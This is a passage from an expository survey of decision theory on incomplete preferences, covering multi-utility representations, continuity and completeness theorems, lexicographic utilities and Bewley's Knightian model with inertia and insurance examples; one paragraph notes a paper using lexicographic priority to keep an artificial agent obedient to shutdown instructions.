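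McCarthy and colleagues meet the first objection with a condition on the rankings themselves. Take two ranked pairs, x ≿ y and s ≿ t. The first pair dominates the second if

αx + (1 − α)t ≿ αy + (1 − α)s for some α strictly between 0 and 1.

Informally, the advantage of s over t is at most some finite multiple of the advantage of x over y. Properness is equivalent to there being one ranked pair that dominates all the others. In the example, the pair A⁺ and A dominates all the others because enough half-point gains on both scores will exceed any other gain. McCarthy and colleagues need only a countable list of ranked pairs such that every ranked pair is dominated by one on the list, a condition they call countable domination.

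The following table gives the main results for preorders that satisfy strong independence. A lottery's upper set contains every lottery at least as good as it, and its lower set contains every lottery it is at least as good as. In the fourth and fifth rows, closeness between lotteries means closeness in expected value for every possible utility function.

| Lotteries | Continuity axiom | Does a representing set always exist? |
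|---|---|---|
| Countable dimension | Mixture continuity | Yes |
| Uncountable dimension | Mixture continuity | No |
| Any dimension, with countable domination | Mixture continuity | Yes |
| Any dimension | Closed upper and lower sets | No |
| Any dimension | Closed graph | Not known |
| All lotteries over a compact metric space | Closed graph, as in the 2004 theorem | Yes |

The second row is the most surprising. McCarthy and colleagues prove that every space of uncountable dimension has a preorder that satisfies mixture continuity but has no representing set. They adapt a construction by the mathematician Victor Klee, which can be described using swaps between prizes. Suppose there is an uncountable list of swaps, each from one prize to another, and one special swap not on the list. The agent doesn't count the special swap alone as an improvement, but does count it as one when it is combined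 with any n swaps from the list, with each of those n carried out at 1/n² of its full size.

Now look for a utility function that respects these rankings but treats the special swap as a loss, say of 1:

1. Each group of n swaps has to make up for the loss, so at full size the n swaps must be worth at least n² in total, or n on average.
2. The list is uncountable, so there is some whole number k such that infinitely many of its swaps are worth at most k each.
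3. A group of k + 1 of these swaps is worth at most k on average, although the first step requires at least k + 1.

There is no such function. Every utility function that respects the agent's rankings makes the special swap at least neutral, so no set of these functions can represent the agent's refusal to count it as an improvement. Mixture continuity doesn't exclude this agent, because any line of mixtures involves only finitely many swaps, and the part of the cone generated by finitely many swaps is closed. The contradiction doesn't arise if the list of swaps is countable. For example, if the first swap is worth 2, the second 4, the third 6 and so on, any n of them are worth at least n(n + 1), which is more than n².

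Countable domination restores the result by reducing an uncountable problem to a countable one. To exclude a change that is not an improvement, McCarthy and colleagues first find a utility function on the smaller space generated by that change and the countable list. They can then extend the function to all other changes because the listed improvements dominate every improvement. But the condition is not necessary. Suppose an agent judges options by an infinite sequence of real-valued scores, and ranks one above another only if it scores at least as high at every position. This preference can be represented with one function for each position, yet countable domination fails, because for any countable list of improvements, a diagonal argument produces another that grows faster than all of them.

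The set of distributions over an infinite compact space has uncountable dimension, so Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem would be false if it assumed mixture continuity instead of a closed graph. McCarthy and colleagues did not know whether closed upper and lower sets would be enough for the theorem to hold in that setting.

They also left open whether a closed graph is always enough on a general space, the fifth row of the table. Leonetti (2025), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, nearly answers this for lotteries that each involve finitely many prizes. If ranked sequences of lotteries always have ranked limits, a representing set exists when the set of prizes is countable, but may not exist when it is uncountable. In uncountable dimension, however, some limits aren't limits of any sequence, and a closed graph must contain those too. Leonetti's proof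 relies on subsequences, so it doesn't cover these limits. A draft of the paper ends with the question McCarthy and colleagues left open, which still seems to be unanswered. Leonetti does prove that a stricter form of continuity gives a representing set for every set of prizes, made up of functions that are zero at all but countably many prizes.

Other extensions keep the closed-graph approach but relax compactness. Leonetti describes one by Evren that covers spaces such as the whole real line, provided each lottery is confined to a compact part of the space. Another, by Efe Ok and Weaver, covers every separable metric space, using utility functions whose rate of change is bounded.

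### Preferences that are not transitive

The theorem depends on transitivity, which makes the cone convex. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) drop transitivity, completeness and continuity. They show that any reflexive relation over lotteries that satisfies independence still has a form of expected utility representation, which uses a family of sets of functions instead of one set. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) calls these sets coalitions. In this representation, p ≿ q exactly when every coalition contains at least one function u with E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u). The ranking now fails only if every function in some coalition gives q a higher expected utility than p.

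If every coalition has only one member, each member has a veto, as in the earlier theorem. Suppose instead that there is just one coalition, containing both u₁ and u₂. A lottery is then at least as good as another if it is at least as high on either score. Lotteries that were incomparable under the earlier theorem become indifferent, so A and B are indifferent, and so are A⁺ and B. But A⁺ is still strictly better than A, so indifference is not transitive. The agent's preferences are complete but still fail the sweetening test.

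With three functions and a coalition for each pair, the rule becomes majority voting, because a ranking fails only if two functions oppose it. Let x score (3, 1, 2), y score (2, 3, 1) and z score (1, 2, 3). Then x beats y on the first and third scores, y beats z on the first and second, and z beats x on the second and third. The agent's strict preferences form a cycle, although they satisfy independence. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) cites results of this kind as support for a strong connection between violations of rationality and having more than one utility function.

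*Representations of cones and applications to decision theory* (Leonetti and Principi, 2022) gives a short proof. For each change d that the agent does not count as an improvement, the proof uses the coalition of all utility functions that make d a loss, so d fails. Any improvement e passes, because e is not a positive multiple of d, and so some utility function makes d a loss but does not make e a loss. The argument separates d from one improvement at a time, so the cone need not be convex or closed.

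Hara and colleagues asked what transitivity adds to the representation if continuity is still absent. Leonetti and Principi answer with a condition on the coalitions. If changes a and b both pass, and every utility function that makes a third change c a loss also makes a or b a loss, then every coalition must include at least one function that does not make c a loss, so c must pass too. Geometrically, c is a sum of positive multiples of a and b, and the condition makes the cone convex again.

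### Constructing the cone without lotteries

All these theorems assume that the agent ranks lotteries. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, constructs a similar cone from a ranking of prizes alone. The construction uses formal sums of prizes, such as "two of A, minus one of B, minus one of C". A move from A to A⁺ is represented by "A⁺ minus A". The cone contains the formal sums for all moves that the agent counts as improvements, and everything obtained by adding these together or multiplying them by positive numbers. Aryal treats two formal sums as equal if the agent is indifferent between them. The utility functions that respect the preference are exactly the linear functions that are never negative on this cone.

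With finitely many prizes the cone is always closed, so one prize is at least as good as another exactly when all these functions give it at least as high a value. Standard software can check this by solving finitely many linear inequalities. With infinitely many prizes, a trade may count as an improvement under all the functions even though it is only a limit of improvements and not one itself.

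Without lotteries, though, the cone contains much less information. The agent in the example ranks only two pairs of prizes, so the cone comes from "A⁺ minus A" and "B⁺ minus B". A utility function then only has to satisfy u(A⁺) ≥ u(A) and u(B⁺) ≥ u(B), so it may put C above everything else. The construction doesn't use the agent's preference for an even chance of A or B over C, which restricts the functions in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's set.

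The method represents only the transitive closure of an intransitive preference, although Aryal presents it as suitable for such preferences too. If x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x, the first two improvements, x − y and y − z, add up to x − z, which is the reverse of the third, z − x. The construction then treats all three options as indifferent, whereas Hara and colleagues' coalitions can represent the cycle itself.

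## When continuity axioms force preferences to be complete

Almost every representation theorem for incomplete preferences relies on a continuity axiom. Authors often introduce these axioms without discussion or call them technical. This matters little for complete preferences, because the usual versions are equivalent if independence holds. For incomplete preferences, the versions fall into two families, closed conditions and open conditions. An agent can satisfy either family and still leave many pairs of options unranked, but an agent who satisfies both can leave almost none unranked.

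### Closed and open conditions

A closed condition requires a ranking to survive in the limit, and an open condition requires a strict preference to survive small changes. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, compare one closed condition with two open ones:

- **Mixture continuity (closed).** If αx + (1 − α)y ≻ z for every α above 0 and up to 1, then y ≿ z.
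- **Archimedean condition (open).** If x ≻ y ≻ z, then (1 − ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Strong Archimedean condition (open).** If x ≻ y, then for any z whatever, (1 − ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε strictly between 0 and 1.

Under mixture continuity, a ranking that holds all along a line of mixtures also holds at the end point. The Archimedean condition rules out a z so much worse than y that the slightest chance of z overturns the preference for x over y. The strong form extends this to any z that is incomparable with y.

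The agent with five prizes satisfies the closed condition but neither of the open ones. It considers one lottery at least as good as another when the first is at least as high on both scores, so it prefers (2, 1) to (1, 1), and (1, 1) to (0, 0). Mixing a chance ε of (0, 0) into (2, 1) gives (2 − 2ε, 1 − ε). However small ε is, this is below (1, 1) on the second score, so the agent no longer prefers it to (1, 1). Mixture continuity still holds, because scores that are at least as high along a sequence of mixtures are still at least as high in the limit.

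The opposite is true of the cautious agent, who prefers one option to another only if it is higher on both scores. Its strict preferences still hold after mixing in a small enough chance of anything else, because the preferred option leads by some margin on both scores. But this agent violates mixture continuity, because it can rank the options at every mixture short of the end point and leave them unranked at the end point, where they tie on one score.

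The two agents disagree only about changes that raise one score and leave the other unchanged. These changes form the two edges of the upper right quarter in the drawing of the cone of improvements. Only the first agent's cone includes these edges.

### Schmeidler's theorem

The clash also arises without lotteries. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved this for preorders on connected spaces, which are spaces that can't be divided into two non-empty open parts. The sums of money from nothing to a million dollars form a connected space, but a finite list of separate prizes does not. Suppose that for every option x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do the options that x is at least as good as. Suppose also that the options strictly better than x form an open set, and so do those strictly worse. Then if the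 agent has at least one strict preference, its preferences are complete.

Giarlotta and Watson, in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, separate the part of the proof that concerns rankings from the part that concerns connectedness. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take x ≻ y, and collect every option that is better than y or worse than x. This set is open. It doesn't grow if we add the options level with y, which are worse than x anyway, or those level with x, which are better than y anyway. So it is also closed. In a connected space, a non-empty set that is both open and closed contains everything, so every option is better than y or worse than x.
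2. Suppose that v and w are in a gap. By the first step v is better than y or worse than x. Take the case v ≻ y, since the other is its mirror image. Applying the first step to v and y, w is better than y or worse than v. The gap excludes the second possibility, so y is worse than both v and w.
3. The options worse than both v and w form an open set. Again, nothing changes if we allow ties, because if an option tied with v and w were at least as good as it, w would be at least as good as v. So this set is closed too. It contains y, so it contains everything, including v. But v isn't worse than itself, so there was no gap.

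*Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) describes the theorem as drawing a substantive conclusion about behaviour from a technical requirement. Uyanik and Khan (2022) recount in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* that Samuel Eilenberg proved a precursor in the other direction in 1941. He showed that if an agent has continuous preferences on a connected set and strictly ranks every two different options, those preferences must be transitive.

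Schmeidler's conditions allow incomplete preferences when the space of options is disconnected. Suppose an agent ranks sums of money by size and holidays by length but never ranks a sum of money against a holiday. The options form two separate pieces, and the agent's preferences satisfy all the conditions. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) credits Khan and Uyanık with a converse of the theorem, by which every disconnected space, apart from a few degenerate ones, allows incomplete preferences that satisfy the conditions. If the options also include lotteries between money and holidays, lines of mixtures connect the two pieces, and the agent must either have complete preferences or violate one of the conditions.

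Choosing a different topology on the options doesn't help much. Giarlotta and Watson point out that each preorder generates a smallest topology in which Schmeidler's conditions hold. If the preorder has both strict preferences and incomparable options, that topology is disconnected, and so is every larger one.

### Lotteries in any dimension

*Continuity and Completeness under Risk* (Dubra, 2010) applies Schmeidler's result to lotteries over finitely many prizes. It shows that if a preorder on these lotteries has at least one strict preference and satisfies strong independence, then any two of mixture continuity, the strong Archimedean condition and completeness imply the third.

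The main step in the proof is to derive the open and closed sets that Schmeidler's theorem requires from conditions on single lines of mixtures. Suppose that p is better than q and gives every prize positive probability. With m prizes, there are m − 1 independent directions in which the probabilities can change, or 2(m − 1) counting their reverses. By the strong Archimedean condition, a small enough step from p in each direction leads to a lottery that is still better than q. By independence, mixtures of these lotteries are also better than q, and they fill a small region around p. The argument requires finitely many directions, because with infinitely many the step sizes could shrink towards zero.

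McCarthy and Mikkola remove the restriction to finitely many prizes. Call two options comparable if at least one is at least as good as the other. Their theorem has two parts, both for preorders that satisfy strong independence:

1. Any two of these imply the third: mixture continuity, the Archimedean condition, and comparability being an equivalence relation.
2. If the agent has at least one strict preference, any two of these imply the third: mixture continuity, the strong Archimedean condition, and completeness.

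The second part needs a strict preference because an agent with a gap between every two different options satisfies all the continuity conditions trivially.

The proof compares any two changes c and d that the agent strictly welcomes by subtracting larger and larger multiples of c from d. The Archimedean condition implies that a large enough multiple of c outweighs d, so at some multiple λ the remainder d − λc stops being a strict improvement. Mixture continuity implies that this remainder is still at least neutral. It can't be a strict improvement, because the Archimedean condition would then allow us to subtract slightly more of c and still have a strict improvement. So the remainder is exactly neutral, and d is worth λ times as much as c.

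For the agents with two scores, let d be a gain of (2, 1) and c a gain of (1, 1). At λ = 1 the remainder is (1, 0), which is no longer a gain on both scores. The five-prize agent counts (1, 0) as a strict improvement, which violates the open condition. The cautious agent doesn't count it even as neutral, which violates the closed condition. An agent who counted it as neutral would satisfy both conditions, but would then ignore the first score.

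When both conditions hold, we can therefore measure every strict improvement in units of c. Any change we can build from ranked changes and their reverses amounts to a positive, zero or negative multiple of c, so the agent ranks it too. If x is comparable with y and y with z, the change from z to x is a sum of two such changes. This means x is comparable with z, so comparability is an equivalence relation, as the first part requires.

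The second part needs one more step. Let w be any change from one option to another. By the strong Archimedean condition, c plus a small enough multiple of w is still a strict improvement. Subtracting c leaves a multiple of w, so that multiple is a combination of ranked changes, and the agent therefore ranks w. Since w could be any change, the agent's preferences are complete.

### The gaps that survive

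McCarthy and Mikkola give an example of an agent that satisfies mixture continuity and the Archimedean condition but has incomplete preferences. The options are pairs of numbers, and x ≿ y exactly when x₁ ≥ y₁ and x₂ = y₂. Two options are comparable only if they have the same second number. Having the same second number is an equivalence relation, so it divides the options into layers, with a complete ranking inside each layer and no comparisons between layers.

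The Archimedean condition holds because if x ≻ y ≻ z, all three options and their mixtures are in one layer. The strong form fails because the agent prefers (2, 0) to (1, 0), but mixing any chance of (0, 1) into (2, 0) moves it out of the layer. McCarthy and Mikkola prove that if the options form a vector space, comparability always has this layered structure under the two conditions.

It is hard to think of a person with such preferences. If the first number is money and the second is the expected number of deaths, the agent could not compare two policies whose expected deaths differed by one in a billion, whatever they cost, so it would not prefer the policy with fewer deaths even if both cost the same.

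More generally, McCarthy and Mikkola note that if comparability is an equivalence relation, no option can be better than both members of an incomparable pair, or worse than both. Yet somebody who can't decide between two careers can usually imagine a third that would be better than either. The agent with five prizes also has incomparable options that are both better than a third. A one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B scores (2, 3), and the reverse odds score (3, 2). Both lotteries are better than C, but they are incomparable with each other.

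If comparability is an equivalence relation, preferences are also complete whenever one option is at least as good as every other. Every option is comparable with that best option, and therefore with every other option. For an agent who considers a sure million dollars at least as good as every lottery over sums up to a million, even the ordinary Archimedean condition and mixture continuity together imply completeness.

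| How the agent ranks pairs of scores | Mixture continuity | Archimedean condition | Strong form | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as high on both scores | Yes | No | No | No |
| Strictly higher on both scores, or equal on both | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| By the first score, if the second is equal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| By the sum of the scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Keeping only closed conditions

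One response is to drop the open conditions, as in the closed-graph theorem. Mixture continuity is the weakest of the closed conditions that McCarthy and colleagues compare, so replacing it with a stronger one can't avoid the conflict.

Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, call a preference fragile if arbitrarily small changes to a mixture can make some strictly ranked pair incomparable. For example, mixing a tiny chance of (0, 0) into (2, 1) can make it incomparable to an option it was strictly preferred to. They prove that every incomplete, mixture-continuous preorder with at least one strict preference is fragile.

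How much this matters depends on the set of utility functions. The five-prize agent's preference for A⁺ over A survives small changes to the lotteries, because A⁺ is half a point higher on both scores. Such changes threaten only the preferences that involve a tie on one score. The problem is much worse for an agent who is sure only that more money is better and so ranks lotteries by first-order stochastic dominance. This agent prefers $600,000 to $500,000, but loses that preference if the larger sum comes with a one-in-a-billion chance of getting nothing, because the smaller sum then gives a higher chance of winning at least $500,000. Real prospects rarely carry exactly the same small risks, so this agent would seldom prefer one to another.

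### Keeping only open conditions

The other family has representation theorems of its own. Evren starts from strict preference and assumes that it is transitive, never ranks a lottery above itself, satisfies independence and holds for at least one pair. The lotteries better than any given lottery must form an open set, and so must those worse than it. On a compact set of prizes, these axioms hold exactly when there is a compact set U of continuous utility functions, with at least one pair that all of them rank strictly the same way, such that

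p ≻ q exactly when E_p(u) > E_q(u) for every u in U.

If every function in U favours p over q, compactness guarantees a smallest advantage above zero, so a small enough change to p or q can't remove it. With a further axiom, p ∼ q means that every function in U gives p and q the same value. In one form, this axiom requires p ∼ q if the same lotteries are better than p as are better than q, the same lotteries are worse, and neither group is empty.

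Karni and Galaabaatar (2012), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, independently proved a similar theorem with a constructive method that avoids convex analysis. According to Evren, their result for lotteries covers finite dimensions and assumes a best and a worst lottery. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, give each lottery an interval of utilities instead of a set of functions. Evren notes that one of their axioms rules out three mutually incomparable lotteries p, q and r for which an even chance of p or q is better than r. A, B and C in the five-prize example are such a trio, so the interval theory can't describe that agent.

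In Evren's representation, every function in U is an Aumann utility, so maximising any of them gives a maximal option. If U is convex and the menu contains all mixtures of its options, every maximal option also maximises some function in U. Gorno shows that closed preferences can also have a representing set consisting only of Aumann utilities, but Evren proves that such a set can't be compact unless the preference is complete or has no strict part. For the five-prize agent, the positive weightings of the two scores come arbitrarily close to u₁ alone, which is not an Aumann utility.

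The drawback is that the agent ignores some improvements. If p is higher than q under one function and tied with it under another, the agent has no preference between them and may choose q. Evren considers this acceptable in a method of finding choices, though a disadvantage from a normative point of view. Galaabaatar and colleagues also call preferences of this kind flimsy, meaning that the agent leaves some pairs of options unranked but ranks mixtures arbitrarily close to them.

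Which drawback is less serious depends on what the functions in U represent. If they represent the interests of different people, a change that helps one person and harms nobody looks like a clear improvement, which favours the closed conditions. Evren treats each function as one the agent might use to choose. If one of them ranks p and q equally, the agent might use it and choose q, so it would be odd to say that the agent strictly prefers p. Aumann found the two kinds of condition "equally plausible" when considered in the abstract, and McCarthy and Mikkola agree.

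### Redefining weak preference

The theorems assume that x ≻ y means x ≿ y but not y ≿ x. Galaabaatar and Karni instead take strict preference as basic and count p as weakly preferred to q if every lottery strictly preferred to p is also strictly preferred to q. Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, shows that this weak preference relation can be incomplete and still have all the continuity properties of complete preferences. This definition also distinguishes indifference from incomparability, and it agrees with the usual one when preferences are complete.

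Suppose again that the agent strictly prefers one option to another when it is higher on both scores. Anything that beats (2, 1) on both scores also beats (1, 1), so the agent weakly prefers (2, 1) to (1, 1). It doesn't weakly prefer (1, 1) to (2, 1), because (1.5, 2) beats (1, 1) but not (2, 1). It also doesn't strictly prefer (2, 1), because the two options tie on the second score. The standard definitions don't allow a weak preference in only one direction without a strict preference. With weak preference defined this way, strict preference can satisfy the open conditions while weak preference satisfies the closed ones.

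The definition needs enough good lotteries to make the comparisons. In the five-prize example, no lottery beats A⁺ or B⁺ on both scores, so each would count as weakly preferred to the other, and the agent would be indifferent between them. Adding a prize better than all the others solves the problem, which is one reason to assume a best lottery. Evren extends the approach to cases with any number of maximal lotteries.

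Evren also asks how this agent chooses. If only strict preference matters, an agent offered (2, 1) and (1, 1) may take either, like the cautious agent. If the one-way weak preference matters, it takes (2, 1), but mixing a tiny chance of (0, 0) into that option makes (1, 1) acceptable. The redefinition makes the axioms consistent, but the agent's choices still follow one family of conditions or the other.

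### Accepting completeness

McCarthy and Mikkola suggest that where the case for both kinds of condition is strong, their theorem could be a new argument for completeness, or even against strong independence. Rejecting strong independence doesn't help anyone who wants to allow incomplete preferences, because Galaabaatar and colleagues derive completeness from mixture continuity and an Archimedean condition without assuming independence, and with only part of transitivity. Their proof applies Schmeidler's method along lines of mixtures.

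An argument for completeness needs reasons to accept the closed and open conditions together. *On continuity of incomplete preferences* examines four closed and open conditions that are equivalent when preferences are complete but not when they are incomplete. We therefore can't tell from examples with complete preferences whether we find the closed condition compelling, the open one, or both.

Suppose preferences have gaps, and a line of mixtures passes from lotteries better than z to lotteries incomparable with z, without a tie in between. The mixture at the boundary must be either ranked against z or incomparable with it. Closed conditions make it ranked and open conditions make it incomparable, so requiring both rules out such a boundary. But a patient who can't weigh extra years of life against better health doesn't acquire an exact rate of exchange by noticing that the boundary of this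 indecision must lie somewhere. The theorem shows that two attractive conditions together force preferences to be complete. Giving up one of them is at least as reasonable as concluding that the patient's preferences ought to be complete.

### Dropping continuity

The remaining response is to require no continuity at all. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove that every preorder satisfying strong independence still has a representation, in any dimension. The representation uses lexicographic utility functions instead of ordinary ones. In the simplest case, a lexicographic utility is a list of functions in order of priority, where each function matters only if all the earlier ones tie. One lottery is at least as good as another when every list ranks it at least as high.

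Both agents with two scores fit this scheme. For the five-prize agent, one list contains only u₁ and the other only u₂. For the cautious agent, the lists are (u₁, −u₂) and (u₂, −u₁). A gain of (1, 0) passes the first list because u₁ rises, but it fails the second because u₂ stays the same and −u₁ falls. A gain on both scores passes both lists.

Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) explains where the priorities come from when preferences are complete. The differences between better and worse options fall into classes, and the order of the classes determines the order of the priorities. Roughly, two differences belong to the same class if enough of either outweighs the other.

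This generality also has a drawback. Without continuity, an agent may let the smallest chance of one good outweigh any amount of another. Lower-ranked considerations then matter only when all higher-ranked ones tie exactly, which is rare when outcomes are uncertain.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a two-item list to make an artificial agent obey an instruction to shut down or stay on. Obedience comes first and the value of the agent's tasks second, so no number of tasks can outweigh disobedience. A finite bonus for obedience would have to grow with the number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would make it impossible to compare the tasks. They concede that strict priority is harder to apply to vaguer rules under uncertainty, since an agent with an absolute rule against killing might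 refuse to drive a car. They leave the implementation to future work.

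## Bewley's model of gaps that come from imprecise beliefs

The agents so far knew the probabilities in every lottery, and their gaps came from having several utility functions. An agent with one utility function can also leave options unranked because it doesn't know how likely the outcomes are. The economist Frank Knight called a situation risky if the probabilities are known and uncertain if they are not. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) made this distinction precise by dropping completeness from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. It also added an assumption about what the agent does when it doesn't rank the options.

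### States, acts and priors

The model uses a setting that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. A state of the world specifies everything the agent is uncertain about, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. An act gives the agent a lottery in each state. The probabilities within each lottery are known, as with a roulette wheel, but the probabilities of the states are not. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. We mix two acts by mixing their lotteries in each state.

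Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, state the axioms for weak preference. The preference is a preorder with at least one strict ranking, and it satisfies strong independence. The other axioms are:

- **Monotonicity.** If f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, then f ≿ g.
- **Continuity.** For any acts f, g and h, the values of α at which αf + (1 − α)g ≿ h form a closed set, and so do the values at which h ≿ αf + (1 − α)g.
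- **Completeness for constant acts.** If f and g are constant acts, then f ≿ g or g ≿ f.

The last axiom gives the agent a complete ranking of lotteries, so any gap must come from uncertainty about the states. Representing agents whose tastes also have gaps requires a more general model.

A preference satisfies these axioms if and only if there are a non-constant utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability distributions over the states such that

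f ≿ g exactly when E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in C.

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f if the states have the probabilities p. The distributions in C are the agent's priors.

With finitely many states, the proof resembles the one for sets of utility functions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to the constant acts and gives the utility function u. Each act then becomes a list of utilities, one for each state, and each linear function that respects the agent's rankings gives every state a weight. Monotonicity implies no weight is negative, so dividing a function's weights by their total turns them into probabilities.

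The set C is unique, whereas many sets of utility functions can represent the same preference over lotteries. We can't rescale the priors separately because a sure gain of one unit of utility is worth one unit under every prior. But the agent's preferences don't show which priors inside C it has in mind. If the only question is whether it will rain, the probabilities 0.3 and 0.6 alone produce the same rankings as all the probabilities from 0.3 to 0.6. The axioms also don't explain where the priors come from. For one common statistical model, *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley, 2011) derives a set of priors from a standardised degree of uncertainty aversion.

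The five prizes can be treated as acts if u₁ is the utility when it rains and u₂ the utility when it stays dry. An agent who considers every probability of rain possible then has the same preferences as before. If instead the agent is sure the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6, B's expected utility is between 2.2 and 3.1. C's utility is 2 in either state, so the agent prefers B to C. Narrowing the set of priors can close gaps in the agent's preferences without creating new ones.

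### A bet on rain

Suppose this agent can take a bet that gives it 4 units of utility if it rains and takes away 3 if it doesn't. If the probability of rain is p, the bet's expected utility is 4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3. Not betting has a utility of zero.

| Act | Rain | No rain | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 4 | −3 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| Opposite bet | −4 | 3 | −1.2 | 0.9 |
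| Bet plus 0.5 | 4.5 | −2.5 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three bets are in a gap with not betting. This couldn't happen to an agent with a single prior. If the agent's probability of rain were above 3/7, it would prefer the bet to not betting, and if that probability were below 3/7, it would prefer the opposite bet. At exactly 3/7 the agent would be indifferent, and adding 0.5 to the bet would make it prefer the bet.

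The gap lasts until the improvement reaches 0.9. A bet improved by exactly 0.9 breaks even if the probability of rain is 0.3 and gains at every higher probability, so Gilboa and colleagues' version of the model makes it strictly better than not betting. In Bewley's original theorem, as restated in Rigotti's *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model* (2001), strict preference requires a higher expected utility under every prior, so the improvement must be larger than 0.9. The two versions differ in the same way as the five-prize agent and the cautious agent, who disagree about improvements that leave one score unchanged.

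### Inertia

The representation doesn't determine whether the agent takes the bet. Bewley therefore added a separate assumption about how the agent acts, called inertia, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it strictly prefers. If the status quo is not betting, the agent refuses all three bets. If the agent already holds the bet, perhaps as a present, it keeps the bet. The utility function and the priors are the same in both cases, so the difference in behaviour can't come from the representation.

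Rigotti calls the inertia assumption "somewhat arbitrary" and notes that the status quo may be hard to identify in abstract settings. But inertia makes choices more informative. Without it, an agent that takes x when y is available shows only that it doesn't prefer y to x. If the agent has inertia and y is the status quo, taking x shows that it prefers x to y, though it may not prefer x to a third available option.

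There is some evidence of inertia in how people invest. Rigotti cites a study by Ameriks and Zeldes in which almost half the sample never changed the composition of their portfolios over nine years, although returns on shares and bonds changed drastically. This fits Bewley's inertia assumption, but investors with precise beliefs might also leave their portfolios unchanged because they find rearranging them a nuisance or don't think about them.

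An employment contract has a more obvious status quo, the worker's outside option. In Rigotti's model, a new worker can't judge precisely how effort affects the firm's output. Without inertia, the employer can induce hard work only if the worker prefers it to every other level of effort, which is impossible when the sets of priors for different levels overlap. With inertia, the worker must prefer hard work to the outside option, but each lower level of effort need only be either worse than hard work or incomparable to the outside option. With or without inertia, under mild conditions, the cheapest contract pays only two wages, such as a flat wage with and without a bonus. Distinguishing more levels of output would make pay depend on more events whose probabilities the worker can't judge.

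### Insurance and trade

In *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, Rigotti and Shannon (2005) study what Bewley's preferences imply for markets. They find that uncertainty leaves equilibrium prices and allocations indeterminate, and that some assets may not be traded. In *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, Dana and Riedel (2010) trace the indeterminacy to the choice of priors. If each agent is assigned a single prior from its set, any equilibrium of the resulting economy is also an equilibrium of the original one, so larger sets of priors allow more equilibria.

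In many of these equilibria, agents trade what they have for something they can't compare with it. Inertia rules this out, and it can also prevent people from insuring each other. Suppose an umbrella seller earns 9 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, while an ice-cream seller earns 1 if it rains and 9 if it doesn't. For both, the utility of an amount of money is its square root. If they share their earnings equally, each gets 5 for certain, which has a utility of about 2.24. What they agree to depends on how imprecise their beliefs are:

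- If both think the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, keeping their own earnings is worth at most 2.2 to either of them, so both agree to share.
- If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, each has a prior under which their own earnings are worth 2.4, so both refuse. They would still agree to a small swap, in which whoever has good weather pays the other 1.
- If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, no swap of any size is better for both of them under all their priors, and they remain uninsured.

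Each seller refuses because, under their most optimistic prior, the weather will probably be good for business. Dana and Riedel prove a more general result for economies in which total earnings are certain. Agents with inertia insure fully against risks with known probabilities, but they may have no insurance against uncertainty if their sets of priors are large enough. Agents who judge each plan by its worst prior would insure fully against both if they share at least one prior.

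### Giving some priors less weight

In Bewley's model any prior can veto a ranking, even if the loss it predicts is tiny. Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, relaxes this by giving each prior p a tolerated loss c(p), so that

f ≿ g exactly when E_p[u(f)] + c(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p.

At least one prior must have a tolerated loss of zero, which means the agent never prefers an option that has lower expected utility than the alternative under that prior. The agent ignores any prior whose tolerated loss is infinite. In Bewley's model, every prior's tolerated loss is either zero or infinite.

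Suppose the agent fully trusts probabilities of rain from 0.45 to 0.6, the loss it tolerates rises steadily from zero at 0.45 to 1.2 at 0.3, and it ignores all other probabilities. The bet loses 0.9 if the probability of rain is 0.3, which the agent tolerates, so it prefers the bet to not betting. For the same reason, it prefers two bets to one. But two bets lose 1.8 at that probability, which is more than the 1.2 it tolerates, so there is a gap between two bets and none. The preference is therefore not transitive. It also violates independence, because a single bet is an even mixture of two bets and none.

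Faro proves that a preference of this kind is transitive only if it is one of Bewley's. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) lists the same result and adds that independence is an equivalent condition. The example shows why, since an agent who could add up acceptable bets without limit would exceed any finite tolerance for loss. Faro's agents can even have cyclic strict preferences. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incompleteness and intransitivity together in data on choices under uncertainty, so people's choices may show both too.

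### Comparing ranges of expected utility

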